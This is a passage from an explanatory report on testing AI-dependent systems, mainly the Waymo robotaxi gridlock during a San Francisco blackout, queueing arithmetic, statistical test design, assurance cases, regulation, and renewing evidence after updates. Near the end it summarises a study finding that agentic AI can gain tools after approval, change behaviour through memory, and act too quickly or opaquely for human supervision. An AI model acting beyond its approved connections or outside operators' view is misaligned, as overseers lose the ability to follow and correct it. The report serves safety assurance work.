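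The emergency hotline also became overloaded. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that, from July 2026, a state law requires companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests at dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that they couldn't say how many people they had added. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo has also created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

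Critics mostly objected to the lack of preparation. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He later said in Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the size of the fleet. Waymo told the regulators that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for their new rules to address. That claim is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, even though Waymo had already started fixing the immediate cause.

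### What the network contributed

It is still unclear whether the cars were waiting only for remote staff or also for the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with remote staff. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this, saying the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, 2025). In its statement the next day and its January filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests and didn't mention the network.

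In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests two more possible causes. The cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company may have managed the queue badly, so that delays grew longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. The published figures can't separate these causes, because a car that drives on after a long wait looks the same whichever one caused the delay. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know when each request left the car, when it joined the queue, when someone opened it, when the answer reached the car, and whether the car accepted it.

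Another large gridlock followed on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display, that some ran out of power, and that many people nearby lost mobile service. Koopman said that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. He may be right, but this is an expert's opinion, not the result of an investigation. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF, unplanned road closures. None of these reports describes a backlog of requests, so the evidence supports only a loose similarity with December: one event stopped many cars together.

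### How 800 vehicles can end up waiting

This calculation uses invented figures, not Waymo's, to show how a service with plenty of spare capacity can fail. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request every two hours. The operators receive 500 requests an hour and can answer 1,200, so they are busy about 42% of the time.

A blackout then makes each moving vehicle send a request every ten minutes, or six an hour. If all 1,000 kept moving, they would send 6,000 requests an hour, five times what the operators can answer. But a vehicle that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another dark signal, so it sends no new request. The queue grows until the moving vehicles send requests only as fast as the operators answer them:

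Moving vehicles × 6 = 1,200

This gives 200 moving vehicles and 800 waiting. The operators clear 1,200 requests an hour, so a vehicle joining a queue of 800 waits 40 minutes (800 / 1,200 of an hour). It then drives for ten minutes on average before it has to stop again.

The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the equation. Extra vehicles therefore only lengthen the queue, as the third row of this table shows:

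| Change | Moving | Waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 400 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Three times as many vehicles | 200 | 2,800 | 140 minutes |
| Half as many requests per moving vehicle | 400 | 600 | 30 minutes |

With 150 vehicles in the area, the operators would receive at most 900 requests an hour, so no lasting queue would form. Withdrawing most of the fleet early would reduce service only slightly, because only 200 of the 1,000 vehicles can move anyway.

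The queue also forms quickly. If all the vehicles are moving when the blackout starts, the number waiting after t hours is 800 × (1 − e^(−6t)), which is about 315 after five minutes and 506 after ten. If the request rate returns to normal once 800 vehicles are waiting, the operators still need about 54 minutes to clear the queue.

The calculation uses averages and leaves out traffic jams. A vehicle stuck behind a waiting one sends fewer requests because it reaches fewer signals, but it is also delayed.

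An outsider can't do this calculation for a real fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. To judge whether 70 is enough, an outsider would also need to know how long each request takes and how often the cars send them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars get such help.

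### Testing the whole fleet at once

A fallback test for a fleet has to cut off a shared service to every unit at once. The tester can do this in co-simulation, using the company's real request software and answer times measured from real operators. The request rate should match the event being tested, because at the average rate the operators would be busy less than half the time.

The tester should cut each service separately, then simultaneously cut those that could fail together. In San Francisco, one power failure affected the traffic lights, Waymo's own facilities and, by some accounts, the mobile network. An alert for a sudden rise in requests will not go off if the requests never reach the operators, so the company also needs an alert for vehicles that lose contact.

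During the run, the tester records the number of vehicles waiting, the longest wait, the time until someone notices and the time until the queue clears. An average wait may not show that one vehicle is blocking an ambulance, so some test vehicles should stop in front of a fire station to check whether the operators deal with them first. Other testers should call the emergency hotline at the same time, because Waymo said the surge in requests also delayed hotline answers.

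What each vehicle does while it waits needs its own test. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that a car typically pulls over when it loses contact. This may be safe for one car, but if each car needs six metres of kerb, 800 need 4.8 kilometres. If there isn't enough free space, some will stop in traffic lanes. Smith points out that some of Waymo's cars blocked each other, so operators may have to free them in a particular order. A test that treats each car separately would miss this. The tester can place all 800 vehicles where the software would stop them, then send a simulated ambulance across the city and compare its journey with one on clear streets.

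The result also depends on whether anyone at the scene can move the vehicles. San Francisco's emergency crews have often moved stalled cars using the controls inside them. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that vehicles without such controls may need towing, which could be much worse when a whole fleet fails.

The run should continue until the fleet is back to normal, because recovery can cause a second surge. When the network returns, hundreds of vehicles may reconnect and resend their requests in the same second. If the software treats each repeat as new, operators will have to answer the same questions again. Permission to cross a junction may also reach a vehicle after a police officer has started directing traffic there, so vehicles should discard answers that are too old. The tester should also let batteries run down during the wait,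 and should repeat the run with an order to withdraw the fleet to depots that have no power.

A company needs both simulations and exercises with staff, because a simulation can't show whether staff will make the right decisions under pressure. Koopman has called for mock disaster drills with city officials, and San Francisco has asked for tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't measure how many units would be waiting for help.

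### Fewer requests or more decisions by the AI alone

A company can also shrink the queue by making its vehicles request help less often. In the invented fleet, operators can answer only 1,200 of the 6,000 requests that a fully moving fleet would send each hour. To keep every vehicle moving, the AI would have to make the other 4,800 decisions alone. If one in 10,000 of those decisions were dangerous, the fleet would make a dangerous one about every two hours, but testing a single vehicle would probably never reveal one.

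The argument for accepting this is that stopping is also dangerous and human help is sometimes wrong. A car that waits for permission fails closed, and when 800 cars are waiting, that may do more harm than a few wrong decisions. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

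However, the requests probably concern situations where the AI is least certain, so its overall record at dark signals is weak evidence of how it would handle those situations alone. Blackouts also create situations that a simple rule doesn't cover. According to Waymo's own account, police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the outage. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems with manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes. Hogan doesn't connect the recall with the changes made after the blackout, but the recall shows that a car that is more decisive at dark signals still has to detect an officer directing traffic.

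Marking a region as blacked out adds a risk, because a false mark would affect every car there at once. The tester should therefore simulate both an accidental false mark and one made by an attacker, and check that the cars still obey working signals.

To decide which requests to drop, a company can record the AI's own decision before each human answer arrives. Reviewers then judge both decisions against the recorded scene, since the human may be wrong. If the AI is almost always right at quiet dark junctions but often wrong where police are directing traffic, the cars can stop requesting help at the quiet junctions and keep requesting it where police are present. The company then has to rerun the fleet test with the remaining requests, because even half the original number would leave 600 vehicles waiting.

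## Deciding what the results support

Networks, security controls, attacks and fallbacks each add conditions to a test plan, and the conditions multiply. Suppose the city chooses six factors at the junction and four levels of each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night, low sun |
| People in the road | 1, 2, 6, 12 |
| Packet loss on the video link | None, 1%, 5%, bursts |
| Other traffic on the radio channel | 100, 200, 300 or 350 messages a second |
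| Car's clock | Correct, 100 ms slow, 500 ms slow, 500 ms fast |
| Car's signature check | Normal, 20 ms slow, 100 ms slow, unavailable |

Six factors with four settings each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, which would take 57 days to simulate at 20 minutes each. Real systems have many more factors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible conditions for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions.

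### Covering every pair

Pairwise testing uses a small set of tests in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 combinations to cover. One test covers 15 of them, so the city needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen tests are enough for five factors but not for six, and the smallest known set for six has 19. Ordinary software may produce a set with a few more.

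This works well if a failure requires only one or two conditions, but some failures at the junction require three. For example, a crowd and a busy radio channel can together delay the warnings, but a car accepts the old positions as current only if its clock is also slow. Six factors at four levels have 1,280 three-way combinations, and 19 tests can include at most 380 of them, so the set leaves out at least 70%. A set of 64 tests can cover them all, which seems worth the extra simulation time.

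Some combinations count as covered even though they aren't effectively tested. If the car's signature check is unavailable, the car rejects every warning, so the test provides no information about crowds or clocks. The check is unavailable in at least four of the 19 tests. The city should test such total failures separately, outside the pairwise set.

A single run per combination is weak evidence. If a combination causes a failure in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it.

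The levels tested should reflect the conditions in which the system will operate. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.101, suggests checking whether the combinations of features in a test dataset match those in the operating environment. A test set that covers every pair of levels is of little use if the radio channel is usually busier in operation than at the busiest level tested.

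### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

A pairwise set is a good first sweep when nobody knows which conditions matter. Once the city suspects a weak spot, a targeted search is more efficient. One kind is compositional falsification, and in another, a program adjusts the conditions after each run to leave the car less and less room to stop. A search can't provide a failure rate because the program selects dangerous cases, so ten failures in 100 searched runs don't mean that 10% of pedestrians are at risk.

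Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare failure. The tester makes a rare condition common in the simulation, then scales the results to match how often the condition really occurs. Suppose radio bursts affect 1% of crossings and a tenth of those crossings end in a late warning, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. A thousand ordinary runs would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time.

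If the tester puts a burst into half of the runs, about 50 in 1,000 will fail. Bursts are then 50 times as common as in the ordinary runs, so each failure counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%. Its typical error is about 14% of its value, compared with 100% for the ordinary runs.

The scaling depends on knowing how common bursts are. If they affect 3% of crossings, the estimate is a third of the true rate, however many runs the tester adds. The city therefore needs good street recordings before it uses this method.

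### What a clean record supports

Suppose no run fails. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

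For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a close approximation. The 50 runs in which BALLAST kept the simulated water plant within its limits are therefore compatible with a violation rate of one run in 17. To show a rate below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 runs without a violation.

The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the runs. Three thousand runs on a dry road provide no evidence about a wet road. The formula also assumes that the tester drew the runs at random from that mix, so it doesn't apply to a pairwise set or a targeted search.

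Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If a hidden pedestrian steps out in front of an approaching car 200 times a day, that rate means a late warning about every five days. Showing that late warnings happen no more than once in ten years would take about 2.2 million clean runs. Not every late warning leads to a crash, because the car has its own sensors, but the city can't demonstrate very low failure rates by counting clean runs on a test track.

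With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.1% after about 4,740 runs. But a tester who plans 2,995 runs and extends the test only after a failure gives the system two chances to pass, so a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should therefore set the stopping rule in advance. If the city fixes the fault, it has a new system and the count starts again.

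### Runs that share a cause

Simulated runs are often less independent than they look. A simulator generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and two runs with the same seed and settings are identical. If a tester forgets to change the seed, 3,000 successful runs can provide no more evidence than one.

Test runs that replay the same recording of network conditions meet the same bursts, so their results tend to agree. A rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per recording and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the city replays 30 short recordings of the radio channel 100 times each and ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to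 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

If every run passes, the pass/fail results can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between runs on the same recording. The city can instead log how many milliseconds each run had to spare and check whether runs on the same recording have similar margins. Without an estimate of ρ, the cautious choice is to count recordings rather than runs.

Using the same simulator for every run is a worse problem, because more runs won't correct its errors. If the simulator leaves out the buses that block the radio signal, every run passes because the signal is never blocked. The 3,000 runs support a claim about the simulated junction, and extending that claim to the real junction requires the comparison with the street.

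### Why component figures don't simply multiply

As a shortcut, a supplier may estimate how often a system works by multiplying the success rates of its parts. For three parts that each work 99% of the time, this gives 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.0%. The result is correct only if the faults are independent and each part's rate holds in the conditions that the other parts create.

When the system needs all three parts, correlation between faults alone has only a small effect on reliability. The system works 97% of the time if the faults never coincide and 99% if they always do. Correlation matters far more for backups. Two cameras that each fail 1% of the time will both be out 0.01% of the time if their faults are independent. If every fault comes from a shared power supply, both will be out 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. Losing warnings in bursts has the same effect, because each new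 warning is a backup for the last.

Figures measured in ideal conditions are a problem even without backups. Suppose the video link delivers 99% of packets, the detector finds a person in 99% of intact frames, and 99% of warnings reach the car's driving software. As in the earlier example of packet loss, about 18.2% of frames then arrive damaged. If the detector finds the person in 80% of those, the result for a single frame is:

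(0.818 × 0.99 + 0.182 × 0.80) × 0.99 = 94.6%

The failure rate is 5.4% instead of 3.0%, although all three suppliers reported their figures correctly. The city would need the detector's success rate on frames from this video link, which it can get only by testing the two together.

### An assurance case for the pedestrian warning

An assurance case sets out what the evidence is supposed to prove. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends dividing a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also recommends recording "defeaters", which are challenges that could undermine a claim. Here is a short case for the junction, with invented results:

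| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When someone steps out from behind the vans, a usable warning reaches the car in time for it to stop in at least 99.9% of cases |
| Conditions | Dry road; car at up to 15 m/s; person at least 35 metres ahead; one car model and software version; valid certificate; no attack |
| Argument | The car stops in time if every step keeps to its time limit and no more than four warnings in a row fail |
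| Street evidence | In 40 hours of radio recordings, five failed warnings in a row followed 0.01% of possible stepping-out moments |
| Simulation evidence | 3,000 clean runs, each with its own seed and its own stretch of the recordings |
| Track evidence | 60 clean runs with a real car and a dummy |
| Known gaps | No recordings in snow; no children among the simulated pedestrians; no access to the carmaker's planning software |
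| Defeater | An hour on the street in which five failed warnings in a row follow more than 0.1% of possible stepping-out moments |

With the 60 track runs alone, a failure rate of up to 4.9% would still be possible. The runs are meant to check that the real car behaves like the simulated one.

The defeater is specific enough for a parked receiver to detect. The cabinet can send 36,000 test warnings an hour, each marking a moment when someone might step out, and the threshold is 36 of these moments. A bus that blocks ten warnings in a row adds six moments to the count, as the message filter's one-second block did. Seven such buses in an hour would exceed the threshold and defeat the claim. A new bus route could therefore invalidate the case without any change to the cabinet or the cars.

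The case excludes attacks because a rate of 99.9% is meaningless when an attacker can choose the worst moment. The city needs a separate claim about attacks, for example that none of those in its threat model made the car hit the dummy. That claim covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this and prefers hazard analyses such as STPA. A common example of the problem is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and missed serious dangers.

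Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the bias doesn't come from the format. A team with a folder of passed tests and no written argument may be just as biased, and an outsider will find its reasoning harder to challenge. Defeaters also give a team writing an assurance case a reason to look for contrary evidence.

The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on who writes the defeaters. A project team under pressure to open the junction could list only defeaters it expects the case to survive. The city would do better to have a separate team write them before the tests begin, and to pay that team the same whether or not the case survives. The Department of Defense manual similarly requires testers to keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see.

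### Binding rules and guidance

A city doesn't have to follow US military procedures, but they are among the most detailed available. The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, has issued binding manuals and optional guidebooks. The manuals include 5000.101 and, for security tests, 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act sets legal duties, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

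| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the department since 9 December 2024 |
| Department of War Manual 5000.103 | Binding within the department since 25 February 2026 |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Guidance, February 2025 |
| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | Guidance, September 2025 |
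| EU AI Act, robustness and cybersecurity duties | Law, but not yet applicable |

Under Manual 5000.101, operational testing "may include" tests of the model alone, but it "must include" the model's interaction with other components and with people. Testers also have to evaluate the consequences of errors and describe any emergent behaviour. The manual doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of runs. Test agencies define what counts as adequate, so an agency could follow the manual and still rely on 50 runs without a failure.

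The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it does not cover a planning agent built on a language model. The Department of War's online list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026, with no changes recorded.

Manual 5000.103 deals more directly with the problems that arise where AI functions, networks and cybersecurity meet. Its tests include intermittent and low-bandwidth connections with realistic data flows, failures that cascade from one system to another, and attacks that use several weaknesses at once. Planners are to include these "as applicable", which leaves them some discretion.

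According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output. It recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs. The guidebook on autonomous systems states that it is "not a directive", but some of its advice reflects binding rules. For example, it recommends statistically designed experiments in which each round builds on the last, and notes that department regulations already require scientific test methods of this kind.

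Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The systems must be as resilient as possible to faults, including those that arise from interaction with other systems, and must resist attacks such as corrupted training data and deceptive inputs.

Under the amended Act, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amended Act also defines a safety component more narrowly. An AI system now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The city's pedestrian detector would probably qualify, but software that uses the same camera only to count traffic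 would not.

If the city puts the detector into service before December 2027, it may have more time to comply. Existing systems generally must meet the duties only after a significant design change, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one.

The car's software comes under different rules because cars belong to Section B of Annex I, a group of products with their own safety laws. Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the EU plans to write matching requirements into those laws. Until then, separate legal duties will apply to the cabinet and the car, and neither set clearly requires anyone to test the whole path from camera to brakes. The amendment lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products, which might help a city that wants to run a joint trial with a carmaker.

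Security certification doesn't show that a system's warnings will arrive in time. A high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A roadside cabinet could meet those requirements and still send its signed warnings too late for a car to stop.

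## Renewing the evidence when a part changes

The conditions in the junction's assurance case include one car model, one version of its software and a valid certificate, but not the firmware in the cabinet's radio. The 40 hours of radio recordings depend on that firmware, which the radio's supplier can replace overnight. If the supplier did so, the detector and the test results would stay the same, but part of the evidence would be based on firmware that the city no longer uses.

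Other owners can cause the same problem. The certificate issuer may shorten the life of its certificates, so the city's usual renewal date comes too late. A carmaker may lower the number of messages a car accepts each second, or start to expect positions in a newer format. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body, lists network, cloud and cybersecurity changes among the reasons a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure".

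### Failures around an unchanged model

On 18 November 2025 the internet company Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. One of its products uses a trained model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads its list of features, the traits it considers, from a file that a database query rebuilds every few minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's access permissions, partly to improve security, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features. The newer version of the company's traffic software failed and returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would also have blocked many real visitors.

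Testing the model with an earlier copy of the file would have revealed nothing wrong. The fault was also hard to recognise in operation. The engineers were changing the permissions gradually, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack. The engineers made the change at 11:05 and the first errors appeared at 11:28, but staff didn't begin to restore an earlier file until 13:37. A shared log of every team's changes might have shortened the search.

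*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for reading breast X-rays. After an upgrade to the X-ray machines' image-processing software, the system began to recall three to four times as many cases, although people could hardly see the difference in the images. The recall rate fell again after the AI's decision threshold was adjusted.

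Mackenzie and colleagues also collected settings from 498 X-ray systems of seven models in the UK. Hospitals were using up to seven software versions of a single model, so a test report that names only the model may apply to few of the machines in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's system. The system had performed well on past images, but a live trial at 12 sites produced data different enough to require a new threshold.

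### Linking changes to tests

The city can't repeat its whole test plan after every update by every owner, because it would never finish. It can work out which results an update affects:

1. Record the whole tested configuration, including the versions and settings of equipment that other organisations own.
2. List the assumptions behind each test result.
3. Link each kind of change to the results that depend on it.
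4. After a change, rerun the linked tests and compare the new results with the old ones.
5. Monitor the assumptions in operation, to catch changes that nobody announced.

The record should come from the machines rather than from purchase documents. Mackenzie and colleagues read the software versions from data stored in the image files, and the cabinet could similarly write its firmware version into each log. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends timestamping evidence and automatically linking it to earlier versions, which makes the comparison in step 4 possible.

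For the junction, the links might look like this:

| Change | Results that still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Radio firmware | Detector on recorded video, video link, signing time | Radio delay and loss, the car's age check, message filter, simulations and track runs with lost warnings |
| Certificate policy | Detector, video link | Expiry and renewal, message size, load on the radio channel |
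| Filter rule | Detector, video link, signing time | False alarms with blocking switched on, recovery after a block |
| Data format | Detector, video link | Acceptance by each car model, message size |
| Car software | Detector, video link, signing time, radio delay | The car's checks, response time and fallback |

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a finer rule. Whoever records a result also records which components it depends on and how strongly. The size of a change then determines what happens to the result:

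| Size of change | Result depends critically on the component | Component is relevant | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the result still holds. With "retest", the result can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it can't support a new approval. If someone records no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

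The proposal is untested, and its only worked example is invented. Its list of component types also leaves out the network, which the city would have to add. A bigger difficulty is deciding which changes count as minor. A radio supplier might call an update of a few lines of code minor even if it doubles the delay. The city should judge the size of a change by its effect on the junction's limits.

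Small changes can also add up, and Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't cover this. After four lost warnings, the car has 13 ms left. A patch that adds 10 ms to the radio delay fits within that margin, but a second such patch would exceed it. The city should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the configuration it originally tested.

When one change affects many results, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests prioritizing retests by their importance for safety and the cost of new evidence. At the junction, a quick measurement of radio delay should come before a week of track runs, because it may show that the runs would be pointless.

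### A firmware update that slows the radio

Suppose new firmware raises the radio delay from 50 to 200 ms. The steps from camera to brakes then take 820 ms instead of 670, and the margin falls from 413 to 263 ms. Each failed warning still adds 100 ms, so the junction can tolerate two failures in a row instead of four. After a third failure, the car brakes 37 ms too late and reaches the pedestrian at about 2.6 m/s (9 km/h).

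A car that enforces the 160 ms limit on data age will now reject every warning, because the radio alone takes 200 ms. The carmaker could raise the limit to 310 ms, but a car with a slow clock would then accept even older positions than before, so the carmaker would have to repeat the clock tests too.

If the carmaker does raise the limit, the earlier calculations for loss and false alarms change as follows:

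| Condition | Pedestrians warned too late, old firmware | New firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Radio loses 10% of warnings independently | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Radio loses 10% in bursts, with another loss after 80% of losses | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| A bus blocks ten warnings in a row every ten seconds | 6% | 8% |
| Filter blocks for 0.4 seconds after each false alarm | Almost none | 0.2% |
| Filter blocks for 1 second after each false alarm | 0.6% | 0.8% |

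Independent losses now make a warning late a hundred times as often as before. The filter with the 0.4-second block has not changed and used to be harmless on its own, but now it alone invalidates the claim that 99.9% of warnings arrive in time. A team that reran only the radio tests would miss this.

The detector's results on recorded video don't depend on the radio, so the city can reuse them to count how often the detector misses three frames in a row instead of five. It can also search its 40 hours of radio recordings for runs of three failures. If these runs follow more than 0.1% of the moments when someone might step out, the claim has probably failed already. If they are rarer, the city still needs new recordings, because the firmware may have changed which warnings get lost. The new firmware might, for example, send warnings in groups, so that one failed transmission loses several.

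The track measurements of how quickly the car brakes after a warning arrives still hold, but the results from the runs with lost warnings don't. The threshold for the parked receiver also needs recalculating. A bus that blocks ten warnings now adds eight dangerous moments to the hourly count instead of six, so five such buses in an hour are enough to defeat the claim, down from seven.

The city could return to the old firmware while it repeats the tests. If the update fixes a serious security fault, keeping the new firmware and lowering the speed limit may be safer. At 12 m/s, braking must begin within 1,917 ms, which leaves a margin of 1,097 ms even with the slower radio. The junction could then tolerate ten failures in a row if drivers and their cars keep to the limit.

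The city can do some of this work before an update arrives. Arndt and Anyanhun propose in *SE for AI* that expected future configurations be tested early. The city could run its simulations with radio delays of 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms, then measure the delay of each new firmware version and look up the result. This saves time when an update changes only the delay, but the simulations don't cover firmware that also changes the pattern of losses.

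### Monitoring the assumptions in operation

Most carmakers have no duty to tell the city about an update, so the city also has to look for signs of one:

| Signal | Assumption it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data age on arrival | Warnings arrive within the time limit | Delays hidden by a wrong clock |
| Rejected messages, with reasons | Formats, certificates and clocks agree | Cars that don't report rejections |
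| Use of fallbacks | Warnings are normally available | Old warnings that cars accept as current |
| Model confidence | Images resemble those in the tests | Confident mistakes, and replayed video |

The city should record the slowest warnings and the longest runs of failures, because neither shows up in an average. It should also track how often the detector finds someone, since a sudden change in that rate may be a sign of an upgrade that isn't visible in the images.

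A signal is useful only if it leads to a decision. Srivastava recommends linking each one to a claim, a threshold and an owner. For instance, if more than 1% of warnings in an hour take over 50 ms, the person responsible for the radio might have to repeat the delay test within a week. If alarms come faster than anyone can review them, the junction is effectively unmonitored, even if the alarms are logged.

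Monitoring also uses the resources it is meant to protect. The radio channel in the earlier example had room for 50 more messages a second, enough for the cabinet's ten warnings. If 50 cars each sent a report every second as well, the queue would start to grow. Cars could avoid this by storing their reports and sending them later over the mobile network. A receiver that only listens could also collect data without adding messages to the channel.

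The monitoring load can increase just when a system is failing. During the Cloudflare outage, debugging tools automatically added information to each error and used so much processor time that they slowed the company's responses. The city should therefore run its failure tests with full monitoring switched on.

Monitoring also gives intruders more ways in. A computer that collects logs from every cabinet needs a connection to each one, and it may store video of the street. If it can change settings as well as read logs, someone who takes it over could disable the whole network of cabinets. The city can limit the damage by letting cabinets send logs to the computer without accepting commands from it. The log computer also belongs in the threat model and the recorded configuration, because an update to it can affect the cabinets.

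### Agents that choose their own connections

So far the procedure has depended on a list of connections, but some AI agents choose their connections while they work. Suppose the city uses an agent to plan ambulance routes. It might query traffic cameras one day, and the next day find a carmaker's data service or delegate part of the task to another agent. Nobody could write a complete interface record for this agent in advance.

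Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, studied this problem in systems that help commanders direct forces. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They conclude that agents weaken all eight:

| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
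|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes | It creates new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses its own sources |
| The set of connections is fixed | It gains tools, platforms and other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step affects the next, so variations build up |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
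| The objective stays the same | It changes its priorities as events develop |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
| A human can supervise the system | It can act too quickly or opaquely for an operator to follow |

The fifth assumption matters most for renewing evidence. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences mixed with the original observations, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The agent's behaviour changes as its memory fills, but its software version stays the same, so a rule that requires retesting only after declared updates wouldn't catch the change.

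Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already have better methods. The study assesses remedies for the first seven assumptions and leaves human supervision largely to later research.

The study's main recommendation is to make narrower claims. Testers might approve an agent only for a defined role, check its whole course of action, enforce rules before serious actions, and measure how much its behaviour varies between identical runs. To detect changes after approval, they could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, including its memory, and give it a sample of live inputs. If the copy and the live agent behave differently, the owner can reopen the approval, but the difference doesn't show which version is better, because the live agent may have learned something useful. The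 study leaves open how large a change should trigger a retest.

There is little research to help set that threshold. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern. It assigned 105 to behaviour and only 14 to whether evidence stays valid over time. Each paper had one main label, so some of the others may also discuss the subject. The counts also don't measure the quality of the research.

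Mirto and colleagues call for explicit expiry conditions that specify which changes invalidate a claim, which signals give enough warning and how much to retest. They illustrate the need with case studies from medicine, industry and transport, but they constructed the defects and chose the thresholds themselves, so the cases can't show how often evidence expires unnoticed in practice.

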